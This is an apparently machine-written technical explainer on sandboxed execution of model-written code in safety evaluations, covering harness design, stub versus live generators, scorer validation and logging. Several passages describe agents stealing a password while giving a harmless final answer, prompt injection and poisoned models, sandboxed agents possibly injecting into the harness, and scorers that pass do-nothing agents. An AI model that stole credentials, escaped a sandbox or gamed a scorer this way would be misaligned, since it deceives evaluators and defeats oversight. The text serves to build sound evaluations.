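# Running Model-Written Code in Sandboxes for Safety Evaluation: Stub Generators and Live Models

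## What is evaluated when a model's code is run?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does, or can do, something harmful. Many such tests need only the model's text, but others have the model write a program, run it, and judge the model by what the program does. Software called a harness manages these tests. It sends each task to a generator, which returns code. An executor runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage. A scorer then turns the result into a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", which the harness logs. The generator can be live, meaning it calls a model each time, or it can be a stub, which returns prepared programs without calling a model.

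Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines, which differ in whether they share a kernel with the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls programs' access to memory, disks and network connections. To open a file or send data, a program has to make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. A container is a group of running programs that are limited to their own files and network settings but share the host's kernel. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as software on a physical one and has its own kernel.

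### Three kinds of evaluation

Some evaluations test whether a model will write harmful programs on request. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes 160 prompts for this purpose, twenty for each of eight categories of malicious software, such as ransomware and rootkits. Each prompt gives the opening of a function and a comment describing what the function should do. GPT-4 graded the answers from 0, a direct refusal, to 5, a complete program. A compiler tested whether the code ran, and the antivirus service VirusTotal checked whether commercial scanners recognised it as malware. Execution matters less here than in the other two kinds of evaluation, because it is hard to write a pass-or-fail test for something as open-ended as malware. GPT-4 refused 13.8% of the prompts and Claude Opus 98.9%, though both models are now several generations old. The distinction between refusing and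 failing is still relevant, since a model that tries to write ransomware and gets it wrong has not refused. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, says that RedCode's sandboxed runner makes it possible to tell refusals from code that is merely wrong.

Other evaluations assign harmless programming tasks and check the resulting code for security vulnerabilities. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) had models write backends, the server-side part of a web application, for 28 applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, 392 tasks in all. It ran each backend in a Docker container, first with functional tests and then with attacks that security experts had prepared. The attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs written by these early 2025 models. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de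 Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) followed 32 models from seven developers across three successive releases, with 380,800 generated programs. In every model family, the newest release wrote more code that both worked and passed the security test than the oldest did, but a gap between working code and secure code remained in every family. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

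The third kind concerns agents, which are models that repeatedly issue a command, receive the result and choose the next command. *SeClaw* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that gives each task a fresh container with files, tools and simulated online services. The framework records every prompt, tool call and file operation, scores both that record and the final result, and then destroys the container so that nothing carries over to the next run. An agent could copy a password partway through a task and still give a harmless final answer, so scoring only the result would miss the theft.

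SeClaw's score combines coverage, *C*, which is the share of predefined security targets that at least one run reached, with *P*, the share of all runs that ended in the unsafe condition. The score is 2*CP*/(*C* + *P*), and a higher score means a more vulnerable model. If every run ends in the unsafe condition but the runs reach only one target in ten, the score is about 0.18. The paper is preliminary and has no model results yet.

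### The file-saving task

In one small, ordinary programming task, for example, the model must write a function that saves an uploaded file inside a given folder. The function receives the folder and the file's name and contents. The scorer checks that the function works and that it never writes outside the folder.

The name of the uploaded file comes from a stranger, who can use it to reach other parts of the disk. In a file path, two dots stand for the folder one level up, so a name that contains them can lead out of the upload folder. Security specialists call this weakness path traversal (CWE-22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard catalogue of software flaws). *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that 79% of the path-traversal cases came from code that did not clean up outside input well enough. Santos de Moura and colleagues found a strong improvement in the flagship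 models of OpenAI and DeepSeek, but for each of the other newest models, at least half of the working programs in this category still failed the security test.

The check must cover both whether the code works and whether it is secure. A function that does nothing never writes outside the folder, so a benchmark that scored only security would give it full marks. Several early benchmarks had this defect. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested both properties on the same program and judged them by what the program did when it ran. Santos de Moura and colleagues used *CWEval*'s 119 tasks.

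### One attempt, from task to log

An attempt is one generation and one execution for one task. In CWEval, the prompt is a partly written source file that contains the function's name and inputs, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. The comment does not mention security because the goal is to learn what the model does without being asked. The tests stay in the harness and are not part of the prompt.

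The generator returns a reply that often mixes explanation with code. The harness has to extract the program, usually by looking for the markers that models put around code. This step often causes problems. For example, a reply may contain two blocks of code, a first draft and a correction, and the harness needs a rule for choosing between them. If it finds no usable code, it records the verdict "no code". Refusals and formatting errors both get this verdict, so the harness also has to log the full reply to distinguish them.

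Next the executor copies the program into a fresh sandbox, along with an empty upload folder and some marker files outside it. It calls the function several times, first with ordinary file names and then with hostile ones. It reports what the program printed, its exit status (a number returned when a program ends, usually zero for success) and its side effects, meaning every file that was created, changed or deleted. A program that exceeds the time limit receives the verdict "timed out".

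Side effects are the scorer's best evidence, because a function can print a success message even though it put the file in the wrong place. Guo and colleagues ran into the same problem with agents, which RedCode tests with a separate set of 4,050 cases built around risky operations. If the operation is to delete a system file, their scripts list the directory in the container after the agent finishes to check whether the file is gone. Each case has one of three outcomes: the agent rejected the request, it tried and failed, or the harmful operation succeeded. They preferred these scripts to a second model acting as judge because a judge can make mistakes and the transcript may not contain the deciding fact.

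A model's answers to the same task can vary, so evaluators repeat the task. Santos de Moura and colleagues drew 100 programs per task from each model. Suppose that for the file-saving task, 90 of the 100 programs save ordinary files correctly, and 60 of those 90 also keep files with hostile names inside the folder. The functionality-security gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The conditional vulnerability rate, the share of working programs that are insecure, is 30/90, or one third. Both measures are useful because the gap can shrink when a model writes fewer working programs, even if those programs are no more secure.

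The log contains the prompt, the reply, the extracted program, the executor's report and the verdict. With an agent, the steps between the prompt and the verdict repeat, and the log has an entry for every turn. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) divides evaluation frameworks into a solving step, which obtains the model's output, and a scoring step, which judges it. The file-saving function first runs during scoring, when the harness wraps it in tests, while an agent's commands run during solving, often dozens of times. If a harness isolates only one step, untrusted code can still run outside the sandbox in the other.

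### Why run the code, and why distrust it

Static analysis tools search source code for insecure patterns without executing it. This takes fewer resources than running the code, but it misses some weaknesses. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) measured what such tools miss by passing 1,355 Python files through two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep. Neither scanner gave a warning for 654 of the files. A language model proposed 394 possible weaknesses in those files, and an agent then wrote attacks to test them and ran the attacks in containers without network access. The agent confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files that both scanners had cleared.

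The study establishes that exploitable flaws get past scanners, but that percentage is not a rate for everyday generated code. Of the 120 confirmed cases, 106 came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky code. SecurityEval, the only hand-curated set of programming tasks among the three sources, supplied 2 from 37 candidates. The same small model, gpt-5.4-nano, both proposed and confirmed the weaknesses, so it could repeat its own mistakes. The attacks confirmed 7 of 35 suspected cases of path traversal. The other 28 may be harmless, or the attacks may have been too weak.

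A careful human reader finds many more flaws than a scanner. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on code from GitHub Copilot, in which a scanner found the targeted weakness in 18% of the samples and manual inspection found it in 74%. But inspecting 380,800 programs by hand is impractical, and some flaws are easy to overlook even in a short function. For example, Python's standard function for joining a folder to a file name discards the folder if the name is itself a complete path from the top of the disk. A line that calls this function looks correct, but running it once with such a name exposes the flaw.

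Running code tests only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Vero and colleagues concede that static analysis can, in principle, cover every path through a program. They respond that a successful attack proves a program insecure, which a scanner's warning does not. A failed attack proves much less. If the scorer finds that a function "never" writes outside its folder, this means only that the function did not do so for the names in the test.

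Model-written code is untrusted because nobody has reviewed it, so evaluators have to assume that it can do harm. Rabin and colleagues list several ways generated code can go wrong, including subtle bugs, insecure examples in the training data, a developer who has poisoned the model, and prompt injection, in which text planted in the model's input changes what it writes. Even an unintended mistake can do damage. For example, an endless loop that keeps claiming memory can crash the machine running the evaluation. In the file-saving task, the harness deliberately passes hostile file names to the function, so a flawed function really does write outside its folder, and on an unprotected laptop it could overwrite the researcher's own files. Rabin and colleagues report, as an anecdotal observation, that researchers do run generated code on personal laptops with little or no protection.

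### How Inspect keeps the model calls outside

A harness designer has to decide which parts of an evaluation go inside the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, develops the open-source framework *Inspect* with Meridian Labs. Inspect puts only code execution in the sandbox. Its documentation describes an evaluation as a dataset of tasks, a solver that produces an answer to each, and a scorer that grades the answers. The solver may be a single model call or a complete agent.

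When evaluating an agent, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model the conversation so far. The model's reply contains a request to run a command, for instance through a shell or Python tool. Inspect runs the command inside the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit, which the evaluator can set on messages, tokens, time or cost. The file-saving task has no loop. One model call produces the function, and the scorer sends the function and its tests into the sandbox.

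The sandbox in this design doesn't need to contact the model, so the API key for model calls can stay outside with the harness. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this separation as a security measure, on the grounds that Inspect explicitly allows and starts everything that happens inside the sandbox. That is true of the commands, but once a program is running, its own code determines what it attempts, and only the sandbox limits what it achieves. The output also has to leave the sandbox, and the institute acknowledges that sandboxed agents might one day use this channel for injection attacks on Inspect's Python code. When it released the toolkit, the institute was mainly concerned about agents damaging infrastructure by accident.

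Evaluators can change the sandbox without rewriting the evaluation because the harness stays outside the sandbox. The toolkit offers Docker containers for getting started and virtual machines for high-risk work. Evaluators can also replace the generator for the same reason. The sandbox receives a program and a command to run it, and the program runs the same way whether a model has just generated it or a person wrote it in advance.

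## Why keep a stub generator beside the live model?

A stub generator lets evaluators test the harness separately from the model. Suppose the harness marks 20% of a model's programs as unsafe in a live run of the file-saving task. The model may really have written that many unsafe programs, or the harness may have extracted the wrong block of code, counted timeouts as security failures, or left files behind from an earlier attempt. With a stub, evaluators know what every program does before it runs, so a wrong verdict points to a fault in the harness or, occasionally, in the prepared program.

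### The interface that both generators share

Evaluators can swap one generator for the other only if both take the same inputs and return the same kind of output. In outline, a task and some settings go in, and text and metadata come out:

```
StubGenerator.generate(task, settings):
    return prepared_answers[task.id], {source: "stub"}

LiveGenerator.generate(task, settings):
    reply = call_model(task.prompt, settings)
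    return reply.text, {source: "live", model: reply.model}

for task in tasks:
    text, metadata = generator.generate(task, settings)
    program = extract_code(text)
    report  = executor.run(program) if program else none
    verdict = scorer.judge(task, report)
    log(task, text, metadata, program, report, verdict)
```

The loop has no special branch for stubs, so a stub run tests the same loop code that live runs use. It doesn't test the code inside the live generator, so the login to the model provider, the retries after a failed request and the unpacking of the reply need their own tests.

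Real frameworks have much the same structure. EvalScope's guide to adding models, *Custom Model Evaluation*, requires every model to supply a `generate` method with four inputs: the conversation so far, the available tools, a rule for choosing among them, and the settings. The method returns a standard output object. The guide uses a stub called MockLLM as the template for writing a live generator. Inspect's *Model APIs* describes a method with the same name and inputs.

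The metadata has to record where the text came from, because even in a live run the source may not be the model named in the settings. Inspect's *Model Providers* describes an option for Claude models in which a fallback model answers requests that the chosen model's safety classifiers decline. If the harness copied the model's name from the settings, it would credit those answers to the wrong model. The live generator should take the name from the reply, and the stub generator should label its output as coming from a stub.

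### Forms of stub

Software engineers call a stand-in for a real component a test double. For example, they test a shop's checkout against a fake payment service so that no test charges a real card. Strictly speaking, a stub only returns prepared answers, while a mock also lets the test check what the mock received, but many tools with "mock" in their names are plain stubs.

Genkit's *Function mockModel*, written for developers of AI applications, describes a mock in the strict sense, one that keeps every request so that a test can inspect the prompt afterwards. For the file-saving task, the test could confirm that the prompt contains the function's name and description but none of the hidden tests. A plain stub would return its prepared program even if the harness sent an empty prompt.

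The simplest stub gives the same answer to every task. EvalScope's MockLLM, for example, returns one short sentence unless the user supplies another text. That sentence contains no program, so every file-saving attempt should end in the verdict "no code". This is enough to show that the harness can get through every task and write a log, but the executor never runs anything.

A stub can also hold a prepared answer for each task. MockLLM, a separate project with the same name, reads a file that pairs prompts with answers and includes a default for unlisted prompts. In an evaluation harness, a task's identifier is a more reliable key than its prompt, because fixing a typo in the prompt would break a match based on its text.

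The prepared answer may be the reference solution, the program supplied with the benchmark as a correct answer. If the reference solution fails, either the task or the harness is broken. Evaluators can also prepare a deliberately bad program, which the scorer should reject. Both are worth having, because a scorer that passes everything will also pass the reference solution.

A stub that stands in for an agent's model needs scripted responses for several turns. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.testing.fake_model* describes a fake model that returns a scripted set of responses. It is included in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for putting controls around language models, for the toolkit's own tests. In an agent version of the file-saving task, the script might list the folder, write the function, try it on one file and submit. Another script could copy a password before submitting a harmless function, to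 check that the scorer detects the theft.

A fixed script sends its third command even if the second fails, so it doesn't test how an agent recovers from errors. Genkit's mock avoids this by letting the developer supply a function that computes each response from the latest request. The test model in PydanticAI's *pydantic_ai.models.test* is cruder and by default calls every tool the agent has. This isn't sensible behaviour for an agent, but it quickly finds a tool that crashes.

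### Stubs in existing harnesses

Inspect Evals is a public collection of evaluations for the Inspect framework. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* requires tests to be deterministic, meaning the same code must always give the same result. Contributors therefore use mockllm, Inspect's stub, for model outputs, and replace outside services with prepared responses so that no test makes a network call.

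Contributors should also avoid starting real containers in unit tests, which are quick checks of single components. Instead, the test supplies the sandbox's output and exit status. This is a good way to check how an agent loop responds to a failed command, but no program runs, so a prepared report of a timeout, for instance, does not show that the executor can stop a program. Inspect Evals keeps tests that build containers in a slower category, which is off by default.

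The BigCode Evaluation Harness, an open-source program for testing models that write code, can score reference solutions without calling a model. This option, `check_references`, appears in the source code of an adaptation by Cerebras, an AI chip maker. When a user turns it on, the function that normally builds the prompts and collects the model's answers returns the reference solutions instead. The option's recommended use is debugging. Cerebras's adaptation only generates answers, and a separate step executes them.

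If a task has no separate way to fetch its solution, that function submits the task's "references", which the option list describes as solutions or tests. An evaluator should check which of these a given task supplies, since running tests as if they were an answer would not show that the task can be solved.

According to the instructions for Harbor, the official harness for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, an installation is ready once it can run the benchmark's reference ("oracle") solutions. Harbor's Oracle agent is a stub that copies a task's solution folder into the container and runs the script inside. The script runs in the container just as any agent's commands would, so this check tests Docker, the task files and the scorer together.

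The examples so far test whether the harness runs and accepts correct answers. 0DIN's *Mock LLM* can also give wrong ones. It comes with 0DIN's Scanner, a tool that sends attacks to a language model and reports the share that succeed. In safe mode the stub resists every attack, so the Scanner should report a success rate of about 0%. In vulnerable mode every attack succeeds, so the rate should be about 100%. A scorer that called every answer safe would give the right result in safe mode but report 0% in vulnerable mode, so a user needs to run both.

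The stub also has a mixed mode with an expected rate of about 50%, but this is a weak check on the scorer. It would probably not reveal a scorer that mislabelled a few percent of answers, and a scorer that swapped every label would still produce a rate of about 50%. A list of prepared answers, each with its correct verdict, would catch both faults.

### Four prepared answers to the file-saving task

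For the file-saving task, such a list can start with four answers.

| Prepared answer | What should happen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation, then a function that works out the file's full path, rejects any path outside the upload folder and saves the other files | Ordinary files appear in the folder, and nothing outside it changes | Safe |
| A function that joins the folder to the file name and writes there without checking | Ordinary files appear in the folder, but a hostile name creates or changes a file outside it | Unsafe |
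| A function with a loop that never ends | The executor stops the program at the time limit and clears away its processes | Timed out |
| A polite refusal with no program | The harness finds no code and executes nothing | No code |

A wrong verdict usually helps locate the fault. If the unchecked function is scored "safe", perhaps the hostile names never reached it, or the executor reports only the changes inside the upload folder. If the refusal is scored "safe", the scorer is treating the absence of damage as success. The never-ending function is most useful when a safe one runs straight after it, because if the safe one also times out, the executor has probably failed to clean up.

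The stub's four answers leave several rules untested. It would help to add a function that does nothing, which should fail because it saves no files, and a program that writes outside the folder and then loops forever. The program fits both "unsafe" and "timed out", so the evaluators have to decide which verdict takes priority. "Unsafe" seems better, because the harm has already happened by the time it times out.

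The list should also include a second correct solution that works differently. For instance, if the first solution rejects a hostile file name, the second might keep only the last part of the name and save the file safely inside the folder. The task as stated allows either, but a scorer that checks for an error message would fail the second. When Terminal-Bench reviewers examined hard tasks from other benchmarks, they found this kind of fault in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks. Its scorer required particular labels and log-message formats that the instructions never mentioned.

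### What a scorer error does to the unsafe rate

Small mistakes in labelling can change a published result considerably. Suppose a stub returns 100 answers, of which 20 are unsafe programs, 50 are safe programs, and 30 are refusals or timeouts. The unsafe programs are 20% of all attempts. If the calculation includes only the 70 attempts that ran to completion, the rate is 28.6%.

Both figures are correct. The 20% is the chance that a request ends in unsafe code, and the 28.6% is the chance that a completed program is unsafe. It would be a mistake to publish one under the other's description, or to compare one model's 20% with another model's 28.6%. *AuditKIT* (2026) presents an evaluation system that assigns each case one of seven statuses and reports success both over all cases and over those with a definite outcome.

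If a bug makes the scorer label all 30 refusals and timeouts as safe, the unsafe rate among completed programs falls from 28.6% to 20%, because the scorer now counts 100 completed programs instead of 70. The rate over all attempts stays at 20%, so an evaluator who watched only that rate would miss the bug.

The opposite bug raises both rates. If 10 of the 30 answers timed out and the scorer labels them unsafe, the rate rises to 30% over all attempts and to 37.5% (30/80) among supposedly completed programs. Any of these numbers would look plausible in a live run, but evaluators know the right count for each verdict in a stub run. They should compare the verdicts answer by answer, because two errors in opposite directions can leave the totals correct.

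### Do-nothing agents and faulty benchmarks

An even simpler stub is an agent that does nothing. It should fail almost every task meant to measure ability. When it passes, the benchmark is giving credit for something other than ability.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent could pass some tasks in τ-bench by doing nothing. The benchmark tests agents as customer-service staff for an airline and a retailer. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent is supposed to look up the rules and decline. The scorer counts such a task as a success if the customer database stays the same. As a result, an agent that stopped immediately passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% of airline tasks passed by an agent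 built on GPT-4o.

A different stub, which replied with the entire database, did slightly better, at 40% and 9.6%. A few τ-bench tasks check whether the agent's reply includes a particular piece of text, which the entire database will contain.

τ-bench was one of ten benchmarks in the study. Zhu and colleagues had first drawn up a checklist from 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, and their own experience. The checklist separates task validity, meaning that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question, from outcome validity, meaning that the score reflects whether the agent really succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in what they reported. These are findings about benchmarks as they stood in 2025, and developers may have repaired some of the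 faults since.

The checklist recommends both a reference solver and a published score for a trivial agent. By the study's assessments, six of the ten benchmarks, including τ-bench, had something that could serve as a reference solver. So τ-bench's scorer could accept correct answers and still pass an agent that did nothing. Only GAIA reported a result for anything like a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

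Zhu and colleagues also used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In trial runs, agents passed one type of attack suspiciously often because they could contact the target server directly, without making the web application do it. Success rates fell by 10% after a fix. Another check searched the database log for a certain command without confirming that the database had executed it, which inflated scores by 32.5%. A prepared program that put the command in the log without executing it would have exposed this fault before any live run.

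A do-nothing answer is too easy to reject to be the only bad answer used to test a check. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of 146 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 24 of them, a do-nothing agent passed the database comparison, which is one part of the official check. In 33 others, the check rejected the do-nothing agent but accepted a near-miss, an answer that is almost right. A developer who tried only the do-nothing agent would have found only 24 of these 57 weak tasks. For the file-saving task, a good near-miss is a function that removes double dots from the file name but still accepts an absolute path.

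The same audit covered 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark on which leading agents score below 1% in the hardest tier. In 27 of those tasks, the scorer accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. One scorer passed an analysis in which random numbers replaced the patients' survival times.

Very low scores can be as misleading as high ones. Terminal-Bench's reviewers collected the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken. In the GAIA2 tasks, a background program never triggered the events the tasks depended on, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. Judged by scores alone, these tasks look difficult. A developer could discover the fault without calling a model, because the reference solution would time out too.

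A benchmark can pass both controls. *Anchor* (2026) describes 300 tasks in Odoo, a business-management program. The scoring script that grades agents gave the reference solutions full marks on every task and a do-nothing run zero on every task. The developers reported these results for their own benchmark, and the results cover only the two ends of the scale. The developers changed the scorer to handle one likely shortcut between those ends. An agent can type any price into a purchase order, so the scorer ignores the typed price and recalculates the spending from the suppliers' offers.

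Submitting a reference solution is a weaker test of a scorer that depends on that solution. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose scorer runs the reference solution to determine the correct final state. If that solution contains a mistake, a stub that submits it will still match the expected state and pass. The paper deliberately introduces seven kinds of defect into the scorer, one at a time, including one that makes it pass every submission, and checks whether a suite of tests detects each one. It also uses the undamaged scorer as a control to check for false alarms.

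Evaluators could do the same with the four prepared file-saving answers. If they replace the scorer with one that always returns "safe", the test on the unsafe answer should fail immediately, while a suite containing only the safe answer would still pass.

In a safety evaluation that counts only harmful acts, a do-nothing agent rightly gets a perfect score, which serves as a baseline. If a live model scores close to that baseline, evaluators need evidence that the model could act, such as success on harmless versions of the same tasks, before they call it safe.

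### What a stub cannot show

A stub run contains no information about any model. If 20 of 100 prepared programs are unsafe, the 20% rate reflects a choice by whoever prepared them, and so does any refusal rate. Reference solutions that solve every task show that the tasks are solvable, but not that a given model can solve them.

A stub can return only answers its author thought of. A live model might write the function in the wrong programming language, import a library that the sandbox lacks, refuse in one paragraph and supply the code in the next, or reach its output limit halfway through a line. Any of these could make the code extractor fail. Harmless prepared programs are also a weak test of containment, so evaluators need separate probe programs to test the sandbox.

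The main objection to stubs is that they give false confidence. A harness may pass hundreds of tests and then fail on the live model's first reply, because the same people wrote the harness and the prepared answers and made the same assumptions in both.

A stand-in can make a run look complete even though the part most likely to fail was missing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a case where the stand-in replaces part of the environment instead of the model. It occurs in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. An agent's requests to read a record reach the simulation. When the agent asks to write to a record, the harness checks only the format of the request and then reports success, although the record has not changed. The developers disclosed this simplification in their paper, but the agent's instructions do not mention it, and the scorer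 for the writing tasks accepts the reported success as evidence.

The objection is right about a harness that has only ever run with stubs. But it is a weak argument for giving up stubs, because a live run is harder to interpret when the harness hasn't been checked. The reasonable response is to claim only that the harness gave the right verdict for these particular answers. In addition to deterministic tests, Inspect Evals requires contributors to run the evaluation from start to finish on a few samples (ten in the guide's example) and read the transcripts where relevant. The guide suggests a fast, cheap model for early testing. Contributors can then add any reply the harness mishandles to the prepared answers, so that later versions of the harness are tested on it too.

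### Stub results under a model's name

Because the stub and the live model share an interface, the stub's output passes through the same code as the model's and ends up in the same kind of log, where someone may later mistake it for a model's result.

Some stubs produce records that are easy to mistake for a real model's output. EvalScope's MockLLM labels its constant answer with whatever model name the user has configured. The documentation of the separate MockLLM project shows an exchange in which the user sends "Hello" and the stub replies that 15 + 15 equals 42. The record lists the model as gpt-3.5-turbo and includes plausible counts of the words processed. A developer testing an application wants this realism, but a researcher who found the record a year later might conclude that GPT-3.5 could not add. 0DIN's stub uses its mixed mode by default, and its documentation recommends that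 mode for producing realistic-looking reports.

A clear name is the easiest way to keep a stub from being used in a benchmark by accident. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* advises developers to include a "gold solver", which submits known correct answers, and to name it so that this doesn't happen. Inspect Evals no longer enforces that document but still recommends it for self-review.

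However, a name that a user can change is not enough. The generator's own code should set the `source` field in the metadata, and the program that compiles results should reject any record whose `source` field is missing or set to "stub". Keeping the identifier that the provider assigns to each reply also helps. In the MockLLM example, the only signs of a stub in the record are the absurd answer and the identifier, which begins with "mock-".

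## What happens in a live run, and when can its output be reused?

A live run uses the same loop as a stub run, but a model writes each reply while the harness waits. The reply depends on the model's version and settings, and it may arrive late, incomplete or not at all. Any of this can change the score, so evaluators have to log enough to tell the causes apart. They can also store the replies and reuse them, which allows several options between a stub and a fully live run.

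### Settings requested and settings applied

The live generator sends the prompt to the model provider along with settings that control how the model writes. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A low temperature setting favours the most likely tokens. The top_p setting limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p* or more.

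NVIDIA's *bigcode-evaluation-harness* lists typical settings for running the BigCode harness on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The temperature is 0.1 and top_p is 0.95. The model writes 20 answers per problem, each with at most 1,024 new tokens. A request times out after 30 seconds, and the harness retries up to five times.

All of these belong in the log, but the settings a harness requests may differ from the ones the model used. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model accepts only a temperature of 1.0. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, so a harness that requests 0.1 could log that value even though it had no effect. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models. Runs before and after that date could therefore have tested the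 same model at different levels of effort, even with identical configuration files.

The harness can introduce the same kind of error. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect includes a fix for simultaneous requests to Hugging Face models. Inspect had been answering all of them with the model and settings of the first request.

### Refusals and unfinished answers

Recent Claude models come with safety classifiers that can decline requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the harness then receives a response with a success status code and "refusal" as the stop reason. The response may contain no text, and a generator that checks only for failed requests would pass an empty reply to the code extractor.

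A refusal can also arrive partway through an answer, and Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial text. In an evaluation, a partial program might still run, and the scorer would then judge code the model never finished.

Anthropic distinguishes classifier blocks from refusals by the model itself. A classifier block is evidence of the service users get, but little evidence of what the model would have written. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger the classifiers, so evaluators shouldn't assume every block was correct.

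By default, Inspect scores a refusal like any other output. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* notes that the score is typically zero, which makes the refusal look like a failed attempt at the task. Evaluators can have Inspect treat refusals as errors instead, but they then need to let the run continue after errors, or the first refusal will end the evaluation.

Retries can hide refusals. One of Inspect's ready-made agents, `react`, doesn't retry a refusal by default, while another, `deepagent`, retries up to three times. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of refusing a request on each try, independently of earlier tries. The step then ends in a refusal 50% of the time with `react`, but only 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of the time with `deepagent`, because all four tries must be refused. The real difference may be smaller, because a classifier may well decline the same request every time, but a refusal rate is still hard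 to interpret without the number of retries.

With fallback models enabled, a single program can contain code from two models. If the chosen model declines partway through a streamed reply (one that arrives piece by piece), the fallback model continues from the partial text. Anthropic's service may then send later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. To evaluate one named model, it is simpler to leave fallbacks off and count the refusals.

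An answer can also stop because it reaches a length limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists one stop reason for the limit set by the user and another for a full context window (the most text a model can handle at once). A program that breaks off mid-line usually crashes, and without the stop reason the crash looks like poor programming.

The BigCode harness has a default limit of 512 tokens, including the prompt, according to its instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Code Generation LM Evaluation Harness*. For the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the prompt alone can take about 1,500 tokens, so the instructions recommend a limit of 2,048.

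The stop reason also helps with code extraction. If a reply has a marker where the code starts but none where it ends, the model may have omitted the end marker or run out of tokens. If it omitted the marker, the program is probably complete, and the harness can reasonably run it.

### Errors and retries

Some requests fail because the provider is overloaded or the harness has sent too many. Inspect retries these automatically, as UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* describes. Retrying is harmless if the failure is unrelated to the answer.

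A timeout is different because it is more likely to discard long answers, which take longer to write. UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* lists an option that abandons any call lasting longer than a chosen number of seconds and tries again. Suppose a model answers the file-saving task with a long, safe function 40% of the time and a short, unsafe one 60% of the time. If half of the long answers time out, each call has a 60% chance of producing a short answer, a 20% chance of producing a long one and a 20% chance of timing out. The harness retries until it gets an answer, so long answers make up 0.20/0.80, or 25%, of the results. The measured unsafe rate is therefore 75%, while the model's true rate is 60%.

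Inspect can also restart a whole attempt after an error. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that this can distort the results. If a bug in an agent affects only certain inputs, those inputs get extra tries and perhaps a better chance of success. UK AISI recommends comparing the retried attempts with the rest, and Inspect stores the original errors to make this possible.

Leaving out the failed attempts can also bias the result. By default Inspect stops at the first error, but an evaluator can allow errors in, say, 10% of attempts, which then receive no score. If unsafe programs crash more often than safe ones, the remaining 90% will look too safe. Inspect can instead score the state an attempt had reached when the error occurred. This makes sense for an agent that copied a password and then crashed, but an attempt that failed because the provider was down should count as missing data.

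Even a successful retry takes time. UK AISI explains that Inspect's time limit includes the wait for a busy provider, while its working limit excludes it. Under a ten-minute time limit, an agent that waits four minutes for the provider has six minutes left for the task. Evaluators who compare models from different providers should use the working limit.

### What the log needs

| Record | Question it answers later |
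|---|---|
| Model version named in the reply, and the provider's request identifier | Which model answered? |
| Full prompt and settings, including defaults | Did two runs ask the same thing in the same way? |
| Raw reply and stop reason | Did the model refuse, run out of tokens or use an unexpected format? |
| Extracted code | Did the harness run the right part of the reply? |
| Errors, retries and fallbacks | Did some answers get extra chances? |
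| Harness version, container digest and limits | Did the programs run under the same conditions? |

A container image is the template from which Docker starts a container, and its digest is a fingerprint calculated from its contents. NVIDIA's settings include both a version label and a digest. If somebody later attaches the same label to a different image, that image's digest won't match the one in the settings.

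The harness version matters because an update can change the prompts. In October 2026 Inspect changed how it combines text and images in some prompts, and UK AISI warned that baseline results might shift when evaluators repeated a run.

### Single answers and agent loops

In an agent loop, unlike in the file-saving task, the model sees what its program prints, so anything that changes the result of a command can also change what the model does next. For example, a slow sandbox might cause a command to time out, and the agent might respond by trying a riskier one.

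Agents also make many more model calls than single-answer attempts do. If each call has a 1% chance of an unwanted refusal or a cut-off answer, an agent that makes 50 calls has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one such problem.

Some agents shorten or rewrite old messages during a run, so the final conversation may not show what the model saw earlier. An agent's log should therefore keep each prompt exactly as the harness sent it. Until October 2026, these edits could also alter Inspect's log, because editing a message changed the logged copies of earlier inputs and outputs.

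### Generating first and executing later

The simplest way to reuse live output is to save the generated programs and execute them in a separate step. In the BigCode harness, the `generation_only` option saves the model's answers to a file without running them. With `load_generations_path`, the harness can later read that file instead of calling a model. It won't execute any generated code unless the user also sets `allow_code_execution`.

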